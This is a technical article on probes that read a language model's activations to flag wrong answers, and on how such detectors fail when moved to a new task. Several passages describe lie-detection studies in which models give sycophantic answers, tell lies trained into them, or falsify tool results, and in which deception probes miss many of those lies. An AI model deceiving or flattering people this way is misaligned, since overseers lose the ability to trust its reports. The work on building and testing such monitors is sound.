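# Predicting when an internal error detector will fail on a new task

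## What an internal error detector is and how it can fail on a new task

Large language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the text of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. An internal error detector is a small classifier, which researchers call a probe, that uses the numbers the model computes while producing an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. Running a probe alongside the model takes almost no extra computation and requires no reference answer. But someone must first train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong from a particular task (the source task). The people who deploy it often want to use it on a different task (the target task).

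Azaria and Mitchell introduced the method for language models in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 short statements, true and false, on six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed each statement to a model and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to tell true from false using only the model's internal numbers, always testing it on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was 71% with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with the newer Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT itself whether the statements were true, with worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. Accuracy varied considerably by topic, even among these simple facts. With Llama 2, the best probe reached 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements.

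### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own vector of numbers, the activation (many papers say "hidden state"). Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the standard construction as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

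where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $l$. Each layer keeps what the previous one produced and adds two things to it: the output $a$ of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output $m$ of a small network that works on each token separately.

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A fifty-token answer therefore produces 1,600 vectors, and whoever builds the probe has to choose a layer and a token. Middle to late layers usually work best. The choice of token also matters a lot. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared positions within an answer and found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, moving the probe from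 the last token to the answer tokens raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a maths dataset, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.92.

### Building a linear probe

The recipe has four steps.

1. Give the model a set of questions with known answers and let it respond.
2. Mark each response right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues mostly used automatic matching rules and dropped refusals; Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had a second language model compare each response with the reference answer.
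3. Store one activation per response, from a fixed layer and a fixed token position.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the activation.

For an activation $h$, the fitted probe gives

$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

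$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

with $y_i = +1$ for a wrong answer and $-1$ for a correct one. (Azizian and colleagues use the opposite signs, so that a high score means "correct".) Each term in the sum is close to zero when the probe places an answer firmly on the right side, and grows the further it places the answer on the wrong side. The last term penalises large weights. It is there because the data are usually thin: Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, who trained probes to catch faulty calls to software tools, had 750 examples per model and used 70% of them for training. With thousands of weights and some five hundred examples, an unpenalised probe can separate its training set by coincidence.

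They rescaled every input to mean zero and unit variance before fitting, and applied the same rescaling to the test data. If activations on a new task have a different average, every rescaled input shifts, and the scores may all shift in the same direction.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers. Later groups found that plain logistic regression does about as well, and most of the evidence on transfer now concerns linear probes. Each probe is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, and to one layer and token position in that model.

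### Wrong answers and lies

Much of what researchers know about how probes transfer comes from lie detection, a related problem with different labels. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy. A model is inaccurate when what it believes is false, and it lies when it states something other than what it believes, intending the listener to accept it. Here, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. Across the paper's 27 models, more training compute was associated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60).

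An error detector needs labels that compare the model's output with the truth, while a lie detector needs labels that compare it with what the model believes. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier honesty benchmarks for often conflating a lack of knowledge with active deception, and Azaria and Mitchell refer to lying in their title although their labels record only whether a statement is true. Definitions of lying also vary within lie detection research. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, even though the statement fits the role.

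When a model makes a mistake in a long multiplication, it usually isn't lying, because it doesn't have a better answer that it is withholding. A probe that responds to a conflict between what the model believes and what it states may well miss the mistake. Lie-detection results are therefore good evidence about how linear probes behave when the data change, but weaker evidence about how often an error detector will keep working on a new task.

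### Measuring a probe on ten answers

Suppose a probe scores ten answers, four of them wrong.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Four wrong and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answers at 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all six correct ones, the one at 0.70 outscores five, and the one at 0.35 outscores three. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

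The probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four wrong answers (a true-positive rate of 75%) and two of the six correct answers (a false-positive rate of 33%). Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes both false alarms but lowers the true-positive rate to 50%. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

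A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using models, reports a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs; at 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Yeats and colleagues measured the false-positive rate needed to catch 90% of faulty tool calls. It was about 34% for models of 70 billion parameters and 50–60% for models of around 8 billion, although most of the probes had AUROCs above 0.80.

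A probe is well calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are wrong. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 should be wrong. In the table, the top five scores average 0.78, and 60% of those answers are wrong. The bottom five average 0.22, and 20% are wrong. The gaps are 0.18 and 0.02, and their average, 0.10, is the expected calibration error when the answers are split into these two groups. A probe can be well calibrated without ranking answers exceptionally well. The probes in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) had AUROCs of about 0.81 and expected calibration errors of only 0.014 to 0.027.

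### What changes between one task and another

Suppose a company has trained a probe on its model's answers to factual questions and now wants to use it on arithmetic word problems, where nobody has tried it yet. The model answered half of the factual questions held back from training wrongly. The probe misses 15% of those wrong answers and flags 15% of the correct ones, so it misclassifies 15% of answers overall.

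Here $x$ is an activation and $y$ is whether the answer is wrong. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)P(x) = P(x \mid y)P(y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts how students will answer, sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. In this case, arithmetic activations would lie in a different region from factual ones, but any given activation would carry the same chance of error on both tasks. The company should expect at least the change in $P(x)$. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven datasets, the arithmetic problems formed clusters well apart from the factual questions, and the difference between tasks was far more visible than the difference between right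 and wrong answers. A linear probe can still fail when only $P(x)$ changes, because it was fitted only where the factual activations were. And if the two regions do not overlap, the company cannot use the factual data to check whether $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same for arithmetic activations, because no factual answer produced them.

Label shift changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x \mid y)$, so wrong answers and correct answers each look the same as before, but their proportions change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of pneumonia, which becomes more common in an outbreak while its appearance on an X-ray stays the same. Suppose the model gets only 10% of arithmetic problems wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the probe then flags 85 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 correct ones. It still misclassifies 15% of answers,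 but most of its alarms are now false, whereas 85% were genuine on the factual questions. The ranking of answers doesn't change, because going from 50% wrong to 10% wrong divides the odds of error by nine for every activation. An answer that should score 0.9 on the source task should therefore score 0.5 on the target task. This correction changes only the constant $b$ in the logistic formula.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ itself, and no single constant undoes it. Imagine that the probe's direction $w$ mostly tracks whether the model is weighing several candidate answers. On factual questions that might accompany ignorance. On word problems it might accompany careful work through the intermediate steps, and so go with correct answers. The same activation would then call for opposite verdicts. A change in marking rules can have a similar effect, for instance if the arithmetic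 grader rejects a correct answer for its rounding. (Label shift also moves $P(y \mid x)$, as the odds calculation shows, but in the same proportion everywhere. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that do not follow that pattern.)

Real changes of task probably mix all three.

### Four ways for the probe to fail

On a new task, a probe's ability to rank wrong answers above right ones can fall nearly to chance. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested probes trained on mathematics errors on a commonsense reasoning test, where their AUROC was 0.54–0.55. Probes trained on the commonsense test itself reached 0.63–0.69, so the activations contained a weak error signal, but the mathematics probes picked up little of it. Changing the threshold cannot fix such a probe, because it flags right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

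Worse, a detector's ranking can reverse on a new task. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the prompt tells a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Probes trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The case is contrived, but it shows that a probe can carry real information with the wrong sign. In use, such a detector would flag correct answers for review and let wrong ones through. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72, but users would first have to know that the ranking was reversed. Published results can hide this failure. Orgad and colleagues report transfer as the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which is reasonable for testing whether a signal exists but means that an AUROC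 of 0.3 is reported as 0.7.

Sometimes a detector still ranks answers reasonably well and only its threshold is wrong, which is by far the easiest of the four failures to repair. If every score in the ten-answer table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the probe would never raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell had this problem when they moved from their prepared statements to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Their best probes had an AUROC of about 0.76 on these sentences but an accuracy of only 62–64%, because they classified about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences, roughly seventy, to choose a new threshold. Their score is the chance that a sentence is true, and the new threshold was 0.87–0.88 instead of 0.5. Accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to about 71%.

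An average can also hide a group of inputs on which the probe fails. Suppose the company's model gets 200 arithmetic problems wrong, of which 180 are one-step sums and 20 involve unit conversions. The probe catches 168 of the errors in the first group and 2 in the second. Its overall true-positive rate is 85%, the same as on the factual questions, but its rate on unit conversions is only 10%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding such groups for classifiers in general. It divides the average change in performance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to changes in $P(y \mid x)$, then searches for subgroups in which either part causes a large decline. A domain expert must first set the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth reporting.

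### What the company can find out, and when

Before it has any arithmetic data, the company can consult published results on how well probes transfer between tasks, which show that they often fail. It can also examine what its own probe responds to, and retrain it with whole groups of tasks left out, then test it on those groups. These checks can help the company predict how the probe will perform on arithmetic, but they don't measure it.

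Running the model on a batch of word problems produces unlabelled target data, meaning activations and probe scores without marks for the answers. The company can see how far the activations have moved and whether the scores bunch up on one side of the threshold, but it can't tell a working probe from a reversed one. If the table's second row, which holds the labels, were missing, the activations and scores for the ten answers would look the same whether the true labels were those shown or all swapped. Yet the AUROC would be 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. Lipton and colleagues point out that detecting a shift and correcting for it from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes. Every method that works at this stage relies on such an assumption.

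Labelled answers from the new task test the detector directly, but the number needed depends on how rare errors are. If 10% of arithmetic answers are wrong, 200 marked answers contain about 20 errors, which is enough to reveal a reversed ranking and show roughly where the threshold should go. Only about two of those errors would be in unit conversions, so the company could mark all 200 answers and still have almost no evidence about the group on which its probe fails.

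## Start from the record of transfer between tasks

In most published experiments on how probes transfer between tasks, researchers train one probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on every dataset. The results form a grid, with each probe's score on its own task on the diagonal and its scores on the other tasks everywhere else.

A transferred probe's score means little on its own. An AUROC of 0.65 is poor if a probe trained on the target task (a native probe) reaches 0.95, but close to the best available if the native probe reaches only 0.68. The transferred probe is also of little use if a method that needs no training reaches 0.70.

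### Ten datasets and a free baseline

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of tasks than earlier groups had. They used ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five datasets contain factual questions, some with a supporting text: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, two versions of HotpotQA and a set about film roles. In the others, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias and Winogrande), decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), judge whether a film review is positive, or solve mathematics problems.

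Most of their transferred scores were above 0.5, but that does not by itself show widespread transfer. Their scoring flips any AUROC below 0.5 to the same distance above it, so chance alone lifts a useless probe's score above 0.5. On 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the AUROC of a probe with no signal would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04, and its reported score would average about 0.53.

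Their second comparison is more useful to the company. As a baseline, they measured the model's confidence by its lowest output score among the tokens that carry the answer, which requires no training or labels. When they subtracted this baseline's AUROC from the probes', most of the apparent transfer disappeared.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the transfer probably came from uncertainty already visible in the output, and that earlier evidence for a universal signal of truth may have been overstated. Equal AUROCs don't quite establish where the transfer came from, since a probe and a baseline can score the same while catching different errors. Still, the company needs to know what a transferred probe would add to a score already available from the output. On the mathematics dataset, the baseline reached 0.89 with Llama 3 8B, against 0.95 for a native probe. With Mistral 7B it reached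 only 0.71, against 0.92.

Some transfer remained after the subtraction, mostly between tasks that call on similar skills. Probes transferred successfully among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, and among the two pronoun datasets and MNLI. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was asymmetric, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

Their grid probably still overstates transfer somewhat. For each target dataset, they chose the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, then trained the other probes at that layer and token. The company can't do this without labelled arithmetic answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a question is unanswerable, shows how much the choice can matter. Transfer failed in four of its six models, and in all six when the layer was chosen using only the training dataset. The study counted transfer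 as failed if the average transferred AUROC was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below the native one, a rule fixed before the first transfer run.

If uncertainty carries over between tasks, detectors built to measure it should transfer better than ordinary probes. *TriLens* (2026) offers some support for this. Its detector converts the activation at each layer into a probability distribution over next tokens and measures how spread out that distribution is. Its AUROC averaged 0.907 when tested on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.848 across the 12 transfers among four benchmarks. A classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's averaged 0.778 and 0.678. The uncertainty detector therefore lost less (0.059 compared with 0.100), though it also started from a higher score.

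### Within factual recall and within mathematics

Azizian and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the company's problem. They used three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini) and seven datasets, including two of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, three sets of general factual questions, worked on one another's datasets. Probes transferred poorly to and from the mathematics datasets and BioASQ, a set of biology questions. The pattern was similar across all three models, both layers and both token positions they tried.

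Other groups have found transfer between factual datasets less dependable. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, using Qwen3 models of several sizes. Neither a standard linear probe nor the paper's own method transferred robustly. The only clearly meaningful result came when TriviaQA was the dataset left out of training. The paper suggests that transfer suffered because the datasets differ in answer format and in the kinds of error they produce.

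Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on the same three datasets. It measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes were 18.9 percentage points ahead on their own datasets and still 15.2 points ahead after transfer. After transfer, Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse on average than the constant guess. Accuracy depends on the decision threshold, so some of the loss may come from a misplaced threshold, even if the probes still rank examples partly correctly. Either way, a company should be cautious about relying on a good result from a model family other than its own.

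A probe's score on its own task is also a poor guide to how well it will transfer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested transfer among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ with Gemma 3 4B. All six transfers were above chance, including those to and from BioASQ, the biology dataset. The BioASQ probe had the highest score on its own task, 0.969, but the lowest transfer scores, 0.626 and 0.646. The Natural Questions probe scored only 0.702 on its own task but 0.809 on BioASQ. Right and wrong answers are evidently easy to separate on BioASQ with this model, so even a mediocre probe can score well there.

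Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems seem to work well on others. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained small neural networks to predict, while a model is still reasoning, whether it will reach the right answer, so that it can stop early if it won't. Networks trained on GSM8K's school-level problems did almost as well on OlympiadBench's competition problems as networks trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker, but the transferred networks beat every baseline in both directions. The result is more impressive because the two datasets differ greatly in difficulty.

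*Knowing When Not to Answer* found the same for unanswerable questions. Probes trained on one of two mathematics datasets and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 in all six models. But probes trained on questions to which nobody knows the answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of those mathematics datasets, despite scoring about 0.995 on their own. Recognising an unanswerable question is a different task from recognising a wrong answer, but both results suggest that if the company can find labelled mathematics answers of almost any kind, a probe trained on them is more likely to work than the one it already has.

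### Across unlike domains

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) measured transfer across more distant subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and finding vulnerabilities in code. It tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and published the average for every pair of subjects.

Their detector differs slightly from the probe described earlier. It reads individual neurons, the units inside the small per-token network in each layer, and scores each one by multiplying its activation by the length of the vector it contributes to the layer's output. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero then selects the useful scores from the hundreds of thousands produced per answer.

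The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.581). The classifiers trained on general knowledge, which most resemble the company's probe, averaged 0.634 on moral judgement, 0.617 on finance, 0.604 on science, 0.582 on law and 0.510 on code. The low score on code partly reflects how little signal there was to transfer, since even classifiers trained on the code task averaged only 0.585.

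Law and science were the exception. Classifiers trained on legal questions averaged 0.698 on science, and those trained on science averaged 0.722 on law. The figures for Mistral 7B were 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains depend on structured reasoning, so similar reasoning may matter more than a similar subject. The idea is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it is based on only one pair of datasets.

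Some rankings reversed. With Nemotron 4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement. With Phi 3.5, classifiers trained on law and on science scored 0.256 and 0.332 on the same target. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to neurons that accompany errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But the reversals depend on the model. For each transfer, the average score across the four models other than the one that reversed was about 0.58 from code, 0.63 from law and 0.63 from science. The company therefore couldn't have predicted a reversal from the pair of tasks alone.

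There are two reasons to treat individual cells with caution. The test sets held between 26 and 264 answers, and with 26 answers a useless classifier can easily score 0.35 or 0.65 by chance. The choice of neurons was also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, the two versions shared, on average, only 47% of their combined neurons. Some of the failure to transfer may come from this arbitrary selection, and a probe that uses the whole activation might transfer better.

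Reversals also occur with ordinary activations. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on the HaluEval benchmark. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. HaluEval presents a question, a passage and an answer together, while TruthfulQA pairs a misconception with a correct statement, so the input format changed along with the subject.

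A high score on the source task can be misleading. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the mathematics probe for the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.956 on held-out mathematics problems but only 0.54 on commonsense questions. This failure may simply mean that a linear probe could find almost no signal on the commonsense task, because the model's native probe also scored 0.54 on held-out questions, although it scored 0.63 in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). The evidence of a transfer problem is clearer for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose native probe scored 0.69 on held-out commonsense questions while the transferred probe scored 0.55.

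Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the model's own verdict when it checks its answer. A probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for one trained on MNLI. The company could therefore infer little about transfer from facts to arithmetic from a published result that covered only the reverse direction.

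### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

The most encouraging results come from Ying and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic (including simple numerical claims such as "99 < 90"), facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Results were similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

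The task was different from those in the failures above, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with them. Ying and colleagues mostly placed ready-made statements in the assistant's reply and tested whether the probe could detect the false ones. Most of the statements concern common knowledge, so the model presumably had the information to reject those that were false. An error detector has to judge answers that the model produced itself, including many for which it had no better answer. Four of the five kinds of statement shared one simple prompt, so much less changed between source and target than when a company moves a detector from trivia to worked arithmetic. Ying and colleagues also chose their layer and training method to maximise transfer among these same five datasets.

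Transfer failed when the situation in which the model speaks changed. The test for sycophantic lies asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. The model's response counted as a lie if it abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these lies. Probes trained on the reversed-expectation data described earlier did even worse on the ordinary statements, with AUROCs of about 0.28.

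The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the sycophancy problem worse. In a separate comparison with a stronger weight penalty and without the ethics data, probes for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it. A transfer result can go out of date when the developer retrains the model, even if neither task has changed.

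The performance of deception probes varies just as widely between tasks. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple facts that Gemma 2 9B appeared to state under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, but individual scores ranged from 0.374, on questions from the MASK benchmark to which the model knew the answer, to 0.984, on a game whose prompt explicitly told the model to lie. Native probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the model's activations almost always contained the information needed to detect deception.

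They also tried other wordings of the two instructions, each aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They needed the labels to choose, so this is an upper limit for the method, and it is still far below the native scores.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) moved several detectors from lies that a prompt requested to lies that they had trained into the model. The median AUROC of one detector, a linear probe developed by Apollo Research, fell from 0.91 to 0.75, which still leaves a useful ranking. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. The threshold, which they had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, was badly placed for the new lies.

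They retrained the probe for each modified model, so outdated activations cannot explain the drop. In one of the three settings, where the model hides its belief about the user's gender, they repeated the test using prompts alone. The probe did poorly there too, which suggests that the kind of lie was enough to make it fail.

Cooney and colleagues also found a fault in the threshold code behind the original Apollo results. With the code corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the published figure of at least 96%. Anyone who relies on a published detection rate should check how the researchers set the threshold.

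### Why two studies of mixed training seem to disagree

An obvious response to all these failures is to train one probe on many tasks at once. Ying and colleagues report that this works when the training mixture includes the target domain. Their probe, trained on all their domains together, performed well on held-out examples from every one, including sycophantic lies and reversed expectations. Azizian and colleagues report that it doesn't work, but their main test left the target out of the mixture. They trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and performance fell substantially for every target.

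The results agree where the two designs overlap. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven datasets, which did only slightly worse than the native probes. So one linear probe can serve many tasks if it is trained on labelled examples from each. This helps a company with a fixed list of tasks, but it doesn't help with a task that has no labels.

A more complicated detector did no better than a single linear probe when both were trained on the six-dataset mixture. Azizian and colleagues built the detector from 16 small neural networks and a component that selected which of them should handle each answer. In another test, they used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the six existing probes. This combination also did worse than a native probe, which means the seventh task required something that the other six probes did not supply.

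Researchers have not settled whether joint training finds one shared signal of truth or several separate ones. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of the seven native probes worked about as well as training on all seven datasets. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a single probe can combine several nearly unrelated detectors. Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer between pairs does not rule out a general truth direction, because training on one task may fail to find it. They also acknowledge that the general directions they found might be combinations of task-specific ones. The distinction matters for an unseen task such as arithmetic, because a shared signal might carry over to it, while a set of separate detectors would have to include one for arithmetic.

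Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, give the best evidence that training a probe on a broad enough mixture of tasks can help with a task outside the mixture. They trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on eight datasets of three other types: answering questions from memory, summarisation and sentence completion. With Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 54% accuracy on the eight datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the broad mixture raised this to 69%, and adding the test datasets' own training data raised it to 79%.

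So training on a variety of datasets closed more than half of the gap. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, since ten worked about as well as 800. Azizian and colleagues' mixtures may have done worse because they had only six training datasets, several of them closely related.

The broad probe's advantage was modest, though. Showing the model a few worked examples and asking it whether each answer was correct gave 65%. Most of the wrong answers came from other language models or from the incorrect options in multiple-choice questions, so the test was closer to judging statements than to catching the model's own mistakes. None of the eight test datasets involved arithmetic.

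### A first expectation for arithmetic

The company's probe comes from a single family of tasks and would have to judge the model's own answers in another. Azizian and colleagues found that this transfer fails. The unexplained asymmetry between TriviaQA and mathematics in Orgad and colleagues' grid gives some hope of a better result, but their scoring would hide a reversed ranking. The general-knowledge classifiers in Vaddi and Vaddi's study averaged between 0.51 and 0.63 on other tasks. A reasonable first guess for the company's probe is an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.65, with a real possibility that the ranking is reversed.

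Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh. With default thresholds, the probes caught an average of 66% of the wrong answers but also flagged 48% of the correct ones. On 1,000 arithmetic problems with 100 wrong answers, a probe with these rates would catch 66 errors and raise 432 false alarms. The company's probe would catch 85 and raise 135 if it performed as well as it did on the factual questions. Results also varied widely between tasks. At the 80th percentile, the probes missed 69% of the wrong answers, compared with 34% on average.

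Model size is another source of doubt, because most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models now in use. Vaddi and Vaddi saw no consistent effect of size between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with up to a trillion parameters and found that all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But they tested only lies that a prompt had requested, and nobody has run a comparable test for ordinary errors.

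The table gives the usual outcome for each relation between source and target tasks, and the evidence for it. Most rows are based on very few models and datasets, so they are better used as starting guesses than as forecasts. The reasons for the outcomes may also differ between rows, since a probe can fail because the target task needs a different skill or because the probe learned a shortcut specific to its source data.

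| Source and target | Usual result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions to other factual questions | Often above chance, but varies by model and dataset | Orgad and colleagues, 4 models; Azizian and colleagues, 3 models; mixed results in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, 3 models |
| Mathematics to other mathematics | Good | *Knowing When to Quit*, 2 datasets; *Knowing When Not to Answer*, 6 models and 2 datasets, for unanswerable questions only |
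| Factual questions to mathematics | Usually poor | Azizian and colleagues, 3 models and 2 mathematics datasets; Orgad and colleagues, 4 models and 1 mathematics dataset, with an unexplained asymmetry |
| Mathematics to school science | Near chance (0.54–0.55) | *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2 models, one with almost no native signal |
| One subject domain to another | Average 0.56, with single results as low as 0.21 and as high as 0.87 | Vaddi and Vaddi, 5 models and 6 datasets, some with very small test sets |
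| One kind of true or false statement to another | Good | Ying and colleagues, 5 datasets, mainly 1 model; the statements were ready-made |
| One kind of deception to another | Unpredictable (0.37–0.98 for one probe) | Natarajan and colleagues, 1 model and 10 datasets; Cooney and colleagues, 2 closely related base models for trained lies |
| Many tasks to a task left out of the mixture | Worse than a native probe; a broad mixture helps | Azizian and colleagues, 3 models and 7 datasets; Liu and colleagues, 3 models and 8 test datasets |
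| Many tasks to a task included in the mixture | Close to a native probe | Azizian and colleagues, 3 models; Ying and colleagues, mainly 1 model |

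## Check what the probe has learned to detect

Published transfer results suggest that the company's probe will do badly on arithmetic, but they don't explain why. The probe may have learned to detect something that happened to accompany errors on the factual questions, such as long answers or obscure subjects, rather than the errors themselves. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. The company can look for shortcuts using the labelled factual answers it already has.

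### How a shortcut earns a high score

Suppose the company held back 1,000 factual questions from training, half about famous people and half about obscure ones. The model gets 15% of the questions about famous people wrong and 85% of those about obscure people. A rule that flags every question about an obscure person, without looking at the answer, would catch 425 of the 500 wrong answers and flag 75 of the 500 correct ones. That is a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 15%, the same as the company reported for its probe. So the company can't tell from these rates whether the probe detects errors or obscure people. Word problems about trains and apples mention neither kind of person, and on those the rule would do no better than chance.

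Real question sets contain cues of this kind. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly without using anything from Llama itself. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Such a classifier can exploit Llama's weakness in certain subjects, or the 50% chance of guessing a two-way choice correctly. It can also exploit grading errors. When a question has several valid answers but the dataset lists only one, the grader marks some correct answers wrong, and does so more often in some subjects than in others.

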